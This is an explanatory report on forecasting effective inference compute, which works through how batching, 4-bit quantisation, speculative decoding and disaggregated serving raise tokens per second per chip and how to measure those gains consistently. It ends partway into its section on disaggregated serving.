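# Forecasting effective inference compute from trends in serving efficiency

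## What is being forecast, and how language models are served

Effective inference compute measures how much output the world's chips can produce through inference, which means running trained AI models on new input. Both better software and more chips increase it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, so inference is usually measured in tokens per second.

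Companies that serve language models keep getting more tokens per second out of the same chips. They store the model's numbers with fewer bits (quantisation). They draft several tokens using little compute and have the main model check them in one pass (speculative decoding). Increasingly, they also process prompts and generate responses on separate groups of chips (disaggregated serving). If these gains follow a steady enough trend, a forecaster can combine the trend with a forecast of chip supply to estimate how much useful inference will be available worldwide in future years.

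That estimate matters especially to people who model the pace of AI research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. In the paper's model, the amount of automated research labour is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

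### Effective compute, for training and for inference

The idea of effective compute comes from work on training. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps) needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2018 the count had fallen 25-fold. Over the same years, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two factors to get 7.5 million, which they interpreted as how many times more compute someone would have needed to reach 2018 results by scaling up 2012 models with more data and parameters but no new ideas. They described this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their paper.

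Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the same formula in a newsletter essay on software progress: effective compute is the compute efficiency gain times training compute. The essay treats the efficiency of inference as a separate matter, and with reason. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, so by their own account they left out the gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from better code for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Those are among the main gains that serving companies have been collecting. An inference version of effective compute therefore needs its own definition:

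effective inference compute = chips in use × capacity per chip × serving multiplier

Capacity per chip is the number of tokens per second that one chip delivers on a reference task with the software of a base year. The serving multiplier is the factor by which serving software has since raised throughput (tokens per second per chip), with the model, the chip, the workload, the speed each user gets and the quality of the output held fixed. It equals 1 in the base year. Suppose a million chips each deliver 1,000 tokens per second on the reference task, and better serving software then doubles throughput. Physical capacity is still a billion tokens per second, but effective capacity is two billion. If several generations of chip are in use, the forecaster calculates effective capacity for each generation and adds the results.

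Fitting a single trend line to tokens per second worldwide would hide the difference between software and hardware progress. In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economics of AI automation, a software improvement raises the output of every chip already installed, while a hardware improvement helps only the chips that companies buy afterwards. The two kinds of progress therefore affect the total at different times, and they need not continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's estimate that world inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year is based on chips alone and excludes software progress.

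Every factor in the formula also needs a stated reference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective training compute is a relative metric, because researchers measure the efficiency gain against a particular level of performance. The choice of reference can greatly change the measured gain. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design at one scale of training and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. Any figure for the transformer's efficiency gain therefore needs to specify the scale.

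For serving, the base year sets the denominator of the efficiency multiplier. If the base-year software was crude, the multiplier will be large because of gains that cannot be repeated. The multiplier also needs a reference model, because a token from a trillion-parameter model takes far more computation than a token from a small one. The reference workload matters as much as the other two. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second from one large open model if each prompt ran to 8,000 tokens. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the same chips and model would produce about 500 million per second, a fortieth as much.

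### Serving gains and model gains

A fourth factor, model efficiency, is optional. Over time, smaller or better-trained models match the test scores of older, larger ones, so the same job needs less compute. The fixed-capability gain is the resulting fall in the cost of reaching a given score, whichever model reaches it. This gain is easy to confuse with the serving multiplier because both make AI cheaper to run.

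Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, used prices to measure the fixed-capability gain. They found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to ten-fold a year at the frontier of price and performance. The decline was about 3-fold a year after they restricted the data to open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can run them, and divided out the falling price of hardware. They call this remainder algorithmic progress and say it may include better training data, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) and mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. None of these increases the number of tokens per second that a chip produces when running the reference model.

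Tadepalli's measure of effective compute uses the fixed-capability approach. Its main input is the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a set score on a test of graduate-level science. Better work at the same cost also counts as an efficiency gain. The measure is useful for estimating how much research labour a stock of chips can supply, but not for isolating the gains from quantisation or speculative decoding. A forecaster who uses it as the serving multiplier will overstate that multiplier.

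Multiplying the two is also a mistake. Prices fall when serving software improves, so a gain inferred from prices already includes the serving gain. If the fixed-capability gain, net of hardware, is 3 and the serving multiplier over the same period is 1.5 (an invented figure), the model-efficiency factor is 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2 and the combined software gain is 3. Multiplying 3 by 1.5 gives 4.5, which counts the serving gain twice. A forecast that includes model efficiency is also measured in base-year work rather than tokens.

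### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The way a chip handles a request explains why serving software can raise throughput. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel. It computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token and saves them in the KV cache, so that it can use them for later tokens without recomputing them. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, it reads its parameters, or weights, and the cached keys and values of all earlier tokens.

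Each stage makes two demands on the hardware. The chip has to do the arithmetic, and it has to move weights and cached values from its memory to the units that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's article uses a simple rule for the time a stage takes:

stage time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

Taking the larger of the two, instead of their sum, is reasonable because one is usually much larger than the other. When they are close, the chip can load the weights for the next layer while it computes the current one.

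*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 14 gigabytes, running on an Nvidia A100, an older chip that reads 2,039 gigabytes per second from memory. Reading all the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds, so a lone user gets at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could handle on the order of 10,000 tokens per second (dividing the chip's peak arithmetic rate by the arithmetic needed per token gives about 22,000). A provider that served one user at a time would leave more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity idle.

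Batching is the remedy. The chip fetches the weights once and applies them to the next token of many users' answers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this in a formula for a single chip, short prompts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. With *N* parameters of *p* bytes each, memory bandwidth *W*, arithmetic speed *C* and a batch of *b* users:

time per token = the larger of *pN* / *W* and 2*Nb* / *C*

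The term *pN* / *W* is the time to read the weights, which stays the same however many users share the read. The term 2*Nb* / *C* is the time to do the arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per parameter per user, and it grows with the batch. The two times are equal when *b* = *pC* / 2*W*. The model size *N* cancels out, so the best batch size depends only on the chip and the number format. For the A100 example, it is about 153 users. Adding users barely increases the wait until the batch reaches that size, after which everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

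Users share a model's weights, but each has a separate KV cache, which grows with the length of the prompt. The caches take up memory, and the chip must read them at every step. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), the size of the caches limits how many people a system can serve at once, and when memory runs out, the system has to discard caches or move them to slower memory, which slows it down.

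### A worked example: Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's article works through the calculation for Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 NVL72. Kimi K2.6 is an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that together read 576 terabytes per second from memory and perform 720 million billion 4-bit operations per second. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and *B* is the number of users in the batch.

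In prefill, each active parameter requires two operations per token, which for 8,000 tokens takes the rack roughly 0.7 milliseconds per user. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond per user. The rack also reads all the weights once for the entire batch. At half a byte per parameter, the weights total about 500 gigabytes and take 0.9 milliseconds to read. Writing the new caches adds almost no time. With 100 users, prefill needs about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and less than 1 millisecond of data movement, so arithmetic limits the speed.

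During decode, by contrast, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic at every batch size. The rack must fetch those 500 gigabytes again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which takes 868 milliseconds per answer no matter how many users share the batch. At every step it also reads about 265 mebibytes of cache for each user, which adds roughly 0.5 milliseconds per user over the full answer. Data movement therefore takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes at most 0.5*B* milliseconds.

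Kimi K2.6 would do worse here without multi-head latent attention, a design that compresses the cache but requires three to four times as much attention arithmetic in decode. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile when the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. This design is a borderline case between the two kinds of software gain because it makes decode faster on the same chip. It belongs under model efficiency, though, because it is part of the model's design and a provider cannot apply it to a different reference model by updating the serving software.

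Prefill leaves memory bandwidth idle and decode leaves arithmetic idle, and serving software can exploit this. In chunked prefill, the system works on the next batch's prompts while it writes the current batch's answers. A full cycle then takes whichever is longer, the total arithmetic or the total data movement:

cycle time = the larger of 1.5*B* and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

Throughput is 1,000 tokens times *B*, divided by the cycle time. The two expressions are equal at about 870 users. Adding users raises throughput up to that point, because they share the time spent fetching the weights, but then throughput stays flat because the rack has no spare arithmetic capacity. Prefill causes this limit, since decode alone would never run short of arithmetic capacity in this example.

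The figure of 870 users is approximate. The article puts the arithmetic for decode at 0.3*B* milliseconds in one place but uses 0.5*B* in the cycle formula. (It describes 0.3*B* as the time for a single decode step, but the calculation works only for a whole 1,000-token answer.) With 0.3*B*, the crossover would come at about 1,090 users. Prompt length has a much larger effect. Epoch AI finds that with 25,000 input tokens the crossover drops to 130 users, because attention arithmetic grows with the square of the context. Memory capacity is not a constraint here, since the rack's 13.4 terabytes can hold the weights and some 40,000 caches of this size.

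### The serving frontier

Putting a few batch sizes into Epoch AI's cycle formula gives the following.

| Users at once | Cycle time (seconds) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 935 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,750 | 2.63 | 667,000 | 381 |

The speeds in the last column are far higher than in practice because the formula omits communication between chips and other delays. Epoch AI later corrects for these by calibrating against measured runs. The table is useful for showing how the speeds change, rather than their exact values. The rate at which one user receives tokens is called interactivity, and it falls as throughput rises. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) expresses this relationship for decode as an identity in which token throughput equals batch size divided by the time between one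 user's tokens. A bigger batch therefore raises throughput as long as batch size grows by a larger factor than the time between tokens.

Measurements on real systems show the same flattening. *SLIM* (2026) ran four older and smaller models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, at maximum batch sizes from 1 to 512. Throughput at first rose almost in proportion to batch size, then levelled off well before the GPU's memory was full. Latency kept rising roughly linearly.

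A provider can also spread one copy of the model over more chips. This speeds up each user's tokens until the chips spend so long waiting for one another that adding more slows the system down. Erdil searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the fastest service at each cost. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, generating a token at the highest attainable speed takes about three times the minimum number of chip-seconds.

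The best combinations form the serving frontier, the curve of the highest throughput per chip attainable at each level of interactivity. The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes such curves in InferenceX, a public benchmark of serving speed. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference*, each curve is specific to a model, serving engine, number format, chip system and length of request, among other settings. To produce a curve, InferenceX tests many configurations and drops any that another one beats, according to SemiAnalysis' *Pareto frontier*. In the table above, the row for 1,750 users would be dropped, because 869 users get the same total throughput at twice the speed each.

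A single rack running a single model therefore has many throughputs, and a figure for tokens per second per chip is incomplete without the interactivity at which it applies. SemiAnalysis warns that a system can reach the highest throughput on the curve at speeds too low for a real-time product.

The difficulty is worse for a trend, because software improvements do not raise throughput by the same factor at every point on the curve. If an engineer halved the time that the Kimi rack spends fetching weights and changed nothing else, then by the cycle formula a provider that promises each user 1,090 tokens per second could go from 100 users to about 610, a sixfold gain in throughput. At 935 tokens per second the gain would be 1.8-fold. A provider that promises 767 or fewer would gain nothing, since arithmetic already limits its throughput. All three numbers are correct serving multipliers for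 the same change. If one data point in a series comes from the fast end of the curve and the next from the slow end, the fitted growth rate is meaningless.

The forecaster has to pick one level of interactivity, or a narrow band, and keep to it. Two test runs seldom land on the same speed, so SemiAnalysis interpolates along the frontiers to compare systems at equal interactivity. Epoch AI assumes a floor of 35 tokens per second, after spot checks found several leading commercial models running at 30 to 60. *Human-Less LLM Serving* cites production targets of 50 to 100 milliseconds per token for interactive use, which is 10 to 20 tokens per second. A band from 10 to 60 would cover both, but it is wide enough for the multiplier to differ across it, so a careful estimate would report the multiplier at several speeds within the band.

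## Estimating the gains from quantisation and speculative decoding

Decoding is slow mainly because chips must fetch many bytes from memory for each token. Quantisation reduces the number of bytes. Speculative decoding fetches the same bytes but produces several tokens per fetch instead of one. Both therefore help most when memory traffic limits speed, and a forecaster can calculate the maximum gain from each in advance.

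### Scaling factors and 4-bit formats

The usual baseline stores each of a model's numbers with 16 bits. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, and the standard 4-bit floating-point format offers 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Few weights fall near those values, so the software first divides each weight *x* by a scaling factor Δ and then rounds:

stored value = *x* / Δ, rounded to the nearest available value

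Multiplying the stored value by Δ gives back an approximation of *x*.

If thousands of weights share one scaling factor, a single large weight raises Δ and many small weights round to zero. If every weight has its own, the scaling factors use up the memory that the rounding saved. Current formats therefore give each short block of numbers one scaling factor. In MXFP4, an open industry standard, 32 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. In NVFP4, Nvidia's format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each takes 4.5 bits. NVFP4's scaling factors can also be set more finely than MXFP4's, which must be powers of two.

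Suppose the largest number in a block is 15. The usual MXFP4 rule sets Δ to 2. Since 15/2 = 7.5 exceeds 6, the largest available value, the software stores 6 and gets back 12. Any number in the block smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi et al., 2026) proposes a rule that raises Δ to the next power of two in such cases. Here Δ becomes 4 and the software gets back 16, an error of 1 instead of 3. NVFP4 can set Δ to 2.5 and recover 15 exactly.

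Engineers can apply this rounding to weights, to activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer) or to the KV cache. Weights don't change after training, so engineers can choose their rounding carefully before deploying the model. Activations differ for every input, so the system has to scale and round them as it runs. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov et al., 2025) reports that activations also contain outliers up to about 100 times the average size.

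Which stage of inference gets faster depends on what is quantised. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, decode speeds up because the chip fetches fewer bytes, but prefill gains little because the arithmetic still runs at 16 bits. Quantising the activations to 4 bits as well lets a chip with native 4-bit arithmetic calculate faster. Quantising the KV cache reduces the memory traffic that grows with the number of users and the length of their prompts, and leaves room in memory for more users.

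### Why half the bits do not mean twice the speed

The Kimi K2.6 example shows how much decode gains from smaller weights. At each decode step, the rack must read the trillion weights, which take 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, and 265 mebibytes of cache per user, or about 242 gigabytes for 870 users. The table gives the total read per step, assuming the cache stays at 8 bits per value and ignoring the small overhead of scaling factors.

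| Bits per weight | Weights (GB) | Caches (GB) | Total (GB) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 242 | 2,242 | |
| 8 | 1,000 | 242 | 1,242 | 1.8× |
| 4 | 500 | 242 | 742 | 1.7× |
| 2 | 250 | 242 | 492 | 1.5× |
| 1 | 125 | 242 | 367 | 1.3× |

Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights speeds up the step by about 1.7×, not 2×, because the caches stay the same size. The speedup would be 1.9× with 100 users instead of 870, but about 1.5× if those 100 users had prompts of 128,000 tokens.

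Fixed delays reduce the gain further. Epoch AI calibrated its model against measured runs and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their stated memory bandwidth and that each decode step took an extra 5 milliseconds at any batch size. With those corrections, the step for 870 users takes about 12.2 milliseconds with 8-bit weights and 9.3 with 4-bit weights, a gain of only 1.3×. This figure is rough because the calibration runs used many different set-ups, but it shows that a byte count alone overstates the gain.

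Delays matter even more when a chip serves one user as fast as it can. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the open model GLM-5 needs about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits and 21 at 4 bits. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could produce about 3,000 tokens per second for a single user with 4-bit weights. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the fastest conventional run on InferenceX reached 181 tokens per second, using 4-bit weights and speculative decoding on a GB300 rack. TileRT, an engine that runs all of decode as one continuous program to avoid delays between steps, reached 340 on requests of the same length, using eight B200 chips and 8-bit weights.

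### What lower precision costs in accuracy

The serving multiplier holds output quality fixed, so a faster format counts only if the model performs as well as before. Egiazarian and colleagues quantised the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and gave it four standard tests, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

| Format | Rounding method | GSM8K score (%) | Four-test average, relative to 16 bits |
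|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | none | 85.1 | 100% |
| 8-bit floating point | simple | 84.7 | 99.6% |
| NVFP4 | simple | 78.4 | 94.7% |
| NVFP4 | best on average | 80.8 | 96.1% |
| MXFP4 | simple | 67.9 | 87.8% |
| MXFP4 | best on average | 75.7 | 93.3% |

The best method mixes the numbers within each block so that no outlier dominates, then rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. Larger models lose less, and Egiazarian and colleagues found that these models can keep 98–99% of their 16-bit scores in either 4-bit format.

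The same researchers found that a single layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ran up to 3.6 times as fast on a B200 at 4 bits as at 16, close to the theoretical limit of 4. The whole model ran up to 2.2 times as fast. The whole-model figure is the relevant one for a serving multiplier, and it covers two halvings of the number of bits, from 16 to 8 to 4.

Better rounding methods can make a format usable without changing its speed. Frumkin and colleagues at AMD tried many methods on six small models and found that the choice of method affected accuracy as much as the choice between MXFP4 and NVFP4. When they kept the weights at 4 bits but gave the activations 6, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B matched or beat its 16-bit scores on all three tests, with 85.7% against 85.4% on GSM8K. This set-up keeps the full saving in weight traffic. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*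 (2026) reports that better scaling factors cut the average accuracy gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 from 10% to under 1%.

The forecaster has to decide how much loss to tolerate. If the limit is 1% of the 16-bit score, Llama-3.1-8B passes at 8 bits and fails at 4 bits in the table above, while the largest models are borderline at 4 bits. Easy tests can hide a loss. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that DeepSeek R1, a large open model, scored only very slightly higher at 8 bits than at 4. But they used GSM8K, and they warn that the leading models score close to the maximum on it and that developers often tune quantised models on popular tests like it.

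### Why quantisation gains run out

A provider can halve a 16-bit weight four times before it reaches a single bit. Patel and colleagues write that the leading AI companies already serve their models at 4 bits, which uses up two of those halvings. The other two are harder because a 2-bit number has only four possible values, and it would take up 2.5 bits in practice if 16 numbers still shared an 8-bit scaling factor. Weight-only methods reached 3 to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy as early as 2022, but Frumkin and colleagues tested nothing below 4 bits and were still working to recover the accuracy lost at 4 bits.

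Each halving also helps less than the one before, as the Kimi table shows. Even if the weights took up no memory, the rack would still have to read 242 gigabytes of cache per step, so the most it could gain over 4-bit weights is about 3.1×. Suppose a provider moved from 8-bit to 4-bit weights during one year of a data series and gained 1.7×. A forecaster who extended that rate for three more years would predict a further 4.9×, well above the limit. Quantising the cache would raise the limit, but the cache's precision can be halved only the same few times.

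### Speculative decoding: drafting and checking

A model can check a text faster than it can write one, because it can compute its probabilities for every position of an existing text in a single pass. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this in a repeated cycle:

1. A cheap drafting method proposes the next *k* tokens.
2. The main model runs once over all of them and computes its own probabilities at each position.
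3. The software accepts the drafted tokens in order until it rejects one, and discards the rest.
4. The main model's probabilities supply one more token, either in place of the rejected one or after the last accepted one.

Each pass therefore produces between 1 and *k* + 1 tokens for one reading of the weights.

Speculative decoding samples tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary decoding if the software uses rejection sampling to decide which drafted tokens to accept. If the drafting method gave a token probability *q* and the main model gives it probability *p*, the software accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is at least *q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which *p* exceeds *q*, in proportion to *p* − *q*.

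Suppose only two tokens are possible. The draft model gives A 70% and B 30%, while the main model gives each 50%. The software always accepts B when the draft proposes it, but accepts A only five times out of seven, so A appears in 70% × 5/7 = 50% of cases. In the other 20% of cases, it rejects A and writes B, which brings B to 30% + 20% = 50%. In general, accepted drafts produce each token with the smaller of the main model's probability *p* and the draft's probability *q*, and replacements make up any shortfall from *p*, so a poor draft slows generation without changing the answer's quality.

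In practice, the text produced with speculative decoding can still differ. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested several drafting methods in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. The outputs varied even when they set the model to pick its most likely token every time. They trace this to tiny rounding differences in the chip's arithmetic, which also affect ordinary decoding. Its average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens as they changed the batch size. But if a provider loosens the acceptance rule to gain speed, the output distribution does change, so a forecaster should not count the extra speed as a gain at fixed quality.

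### The speed-up formula

Let α be the chance that a drafted token passes the check, given that all earlier ones in the draft passed. If α is the same at every position, the chance that the first *i* tokens all pass is α to the power *i*. Adding these chances for each position, plus the one token that every pass guarantees, gives:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^*k* = (1 − α^(*k*+1)) / (1 − α)

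Drafting takes time too. If drafting one token takes a fraction *c* of an ordinary decode step, the whole cycle takes 1 + *ck* steps, so:

speed-up = (1 − α^(*k*+1)) / ((1 − α)(1 + *ck*))

Liu and colleagues credit this formula to a 2023 paper by Leviathan and colleagues, one of two that introduced speculative decoding. With α = 0.8, *k* = 3 and *c* = 0.05, a pass yields 2.95 tokens on average and the speed-up is 2.95 / 1.15 = 2.57×. The formula assumes that checking four tokens takes no longer than an ordinary step, which is roughly true when the system spends its time fetching weights.

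Longer drafts have diminishing returns. At α = 0.8, even a draft of unlimited length would yield only five tokens per pass, and after accounting for drafting time, the speed-up peaks at about 3.1× with eight drafted tokens. Further progress has to come from better or faster drafting.

### Drafting methods and how often their guesses pass

The original approach drafts tokens with a small model from the same family as the main one, and the speedup depends heavily on the size gap between them. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues measured an acceptance rate of 75% when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and 81% when a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafted for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. But drafting a token took about 12.5% as long as a main-model step for Llama and 37.5% as long for Qwen3. If those acceptance rates are used as α, the formula gives a speedup of about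 2.0× for Llama and 1.4× for Qwen3, despite Qwen3's higher acceptance rate.

Other methods avoid running a second model. N-gram drafting copies phrases from earlier in the text, which takes almost no compute and works well when the model is editing code already in its context. EAGLE and its successor EAGLE-3 add a small prediction layer to a model that has already been trained. Multi-token prediction (MTP) builds such layers into the model and trains them along with it.

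MTP is a borderline case for the accounting, like Kimi's compressed cache. If the reference model comes with MTP layers, switching them on counts as a gain in serving efficiency, but a provider cannot use a software update to add them to a model that lacks them.

The acceptance rate also falls at later positions in the draft. For GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with MTP, Liu and colleagues measured rates of 0.92 at the first drafted position, 0.68 at the second and 0.38 at the third on a set of graduate-level science questions. The published model includes only the layer for predicting the first drafted token, and the software reuses it for the other two. A single α fits such a model poorly, so a forecaster who has acceptance rates for each position should use those instead.

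The gain from speculative decoding also depends on the task. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi et al., 2026) compared methods on 880 prompts in 11 categories, with three drafted tokens and 32 requests at a time. The table shows some of the results for a model that always picks its most likely token. Every row except the last gives the average number of tokens per pass, out of a maximum of four.

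| Task | Llama 3.3 70B, n-gram | Llama 3.3 70B, small model | Llama 3.3 70B, EAGLE-3 | DeepSeek R1, MTP | Qwen3-Next, MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.54 | 2.72 | 3.00 | 2.76 | 3.34 |
| Maths | 1.43 | 2.43 | 2.45 | 2.77 | 3.13 |
| Multilingual | 1.91 | 2.59 | 1.71 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| Roleplay | 1.15 | 2.14 | 2.04 | 2.14 | 2.09 |
| All 11 categories | 1.41 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.55 | 2.81 |
| Measured speed-up | 0.88× | 1.60× | 1.90× | 1.45× | 1.20× |

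Predictable text such as code yields more tokens per pass than creative writing. EAGLE-3 does badly on multilingual prompts partly because its drafts use a reduced vocabulary, which lacks about 22% of the tokens needed for those prompts. Randomness also lowers acceptance. When the model sampled freely, the small drafting model's speed-up fell from 1.60× to 1.15×. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites early experiments in which acceptance rates for T5-XXL, an older Google model, ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on the drafting model and the sampling settings.

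### Why the gain shrinks in large batches

The speedups in the last row of the table are well below the tokens per pass. DeepSeek R1 produced 2.55 tokens per pass but ran only 1.45 times as fast. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that each cycle of drafting and checking took about as long as 1.8 ordinary steps. For Qwen3-Next, it took about as long as 2.3. The assumption that checking takes only as long as one ordinary step fails even at this moderate batch size.

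Replacing that assumption with a measured cost *v*, in ordinary steps, gives:

speed-up = tokens per pass / (*v* + *ck*)

With 2.95 tokens per pass and *c* = 0.05, the speed-up drops from 2.57× to 1.37× when checking takes two steps, and it disappears at 2.8 steps. When arithmetic fully limits the speed, checking four tokens takes about four times as long as producing one. Speculative decoding then slows the system to 0.71× its speed without it, because the chip must also do the arithmetic for rejected tokens and no longer has idle capacity for it.

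In most measurements, the speed-up from speculative decoding shrinks as batch size grows. With EAGLE on an 8-billion-parameter Llama solving GSM8K problems, Liu and colleagues saw it fall from 1.73× at a batch size of 1 to 1.21× at 128. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested EAGLE-3 on a coding agent built on Qwen3-8B. The agent ran more than 2.5 times as fast with one request at a time, but above a maximum batch size of 32, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. Because the batch size at which the benefit ends differs between these set-ups, a forecaster cannot apply the break-even point from one set-up to another.

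The gain from speculative decoding does not always fall as batch size grows. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that it fell for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but rose for Llama 3.1 8B. Long prompts can also keep decoding memory-limited in large batches, because each user's cache is large.

Papers disagree about how well speculative decoding suits mixture-of-experts models. Abramovich and colleagues argue that it suits them because each token uses only a few of the model's experts (the blocks of parameters it chooses among), so arithmetic rarely limits speed. Patel and colleagues point out that the extra drafted tokens may need different experts, in which case the system must fetch more weights. Batch size may explain the difference. In Patel and colleagues' profiling, 32 tokens at a time used 50–60% of DeepSeek R1's experts in each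 layer. Checking four tokens for each of 32 users means processing 128 tokens, which would need nearly all the experts if the choice were random. The weight traffic would then rise by a factor of up to about 1.8, in line with the SPEED-Bench results, where a round of speculative decoding took the equivalent of 1.8 ordinary steps. In much larger batches the system reads all the experts even without speculative decoding, so this extra traffic disappears.

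The batch size depends on how many requests arrive, so a provider does not choose it directly. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law, which states that the average number of requests in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time each request takes. Kong's model matches measured delays in vLLM and explains why the speed-up often shrinks at busy times. Providers can respond by drafting fewer tokens. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, Abramovich and colleagues found that drafts of three tokens worked better in small batches and drafts of one token in large ones. A provider can also switch speculative decoding off, so the speed-up in a well-run service should never fall much below 1×.

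### From $2.35 to $0.11

InferenceX reports the most dramatic gain. Patel and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 at 4 bits on Nvidia's GB300 chips, with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per request. At 150 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost about $2.35 without multi-token prediction (MTP) and about $0.11 with it. The chips cost the same per hour in both cases, so the difference reflects a roughly 21-fold rise in throughput.

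No drafting method that yields two or three tokens per pass can do this at a fixed batch size. Holding each user's speed fixed instead changes the calculation, because the provider can use the time saved to serve more people. Suppose speculative decoding on the Kimi rack works as in the formula's example, with 2.95 tokens per pass and four tokens to check. Data movement, including drafting, then falls to 39% of its former value, while the arithmetic rises from 1.5 to about 1.68 milliseconds per user. The table shows how many users the rack can serve at each speed.

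| Tokens per second, each user | Users without speculative decoding | Users with it | Throughput gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 10 | 521 | 52× |
| 1,088 | 100 | 548 | 5.5× |
| 935 | 400 | 637 | 1.6× |
| 767 | 869 | 777 | 0.9× |

As before, the speeds are unrealistically high, but the pattern explains the InferenceX result. Near the highest speed it can reach without speculative decoding, the system can serve very few users at once, so almost any improvement multiplies its throughput many times. A GB300 without MTP is probably near that limit at 150 tokens per second. At the slow end of the curve, arithmetic already limits throughput, so speculative decoding gives no gain. Epoch AI estimates that it raises overall throughput by 1.6–2×, after accounting for prefill, which it does not speed up.

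The test data add a smaller uncertainty because InferenceX sends random text to the models. Abramovich and colleagues found that random input overstated the throughput of GPT-OSS 120B with speculative decoding by 23% on average. Patel and colleagues address this kind of objection by showing that draft tokens are accepted at similar rates on their random prompts and on MT-Bench, a set of real prompts. But MT-Bench is small, and Abramovich and colleagues consider it too narrow to represent what users ask. An error of 23% would matter in an estimate of annual growth, but it could not produce a 21-fold gain.

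The fast end of the curve matters little to a forecast of the world's total output, because chips that run there produce few tokens. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput about 30-fold, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per chip. Suppose 95% of chips serve ordinary users and gain 1.5× from speculative decoding, while 5% run a premium service with a thirtieth of the throughput and gain 21×. The shares and the 1.5× are invented. Total output then rises 1.53-fold, so applying the 21-fold gain to every chip would overstate the total by a factor of nearly 14.

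## Disaggregated serving, and how the gains combine

Quantisation and speculative decoding reduce the memory traffic behind each output token. Disaggregated serving leaves the total work roughly unchanged but processes prompts and generates answers on separate groups of chips. Processing prompts then no longer delays answers, and engineers can set up each group for one job. A forecaster can't calculate that benefit from the number of bytes moved, so the estimates come mostly from simulations and running systems.

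### How prompts delay answers

Processing a long prompt takes much longer than a decode step. If both stages share a chip, a new prompt that joins the batch delays every answer in progress. The prompt also takes longer to process, because the chip is decoding at the same time.

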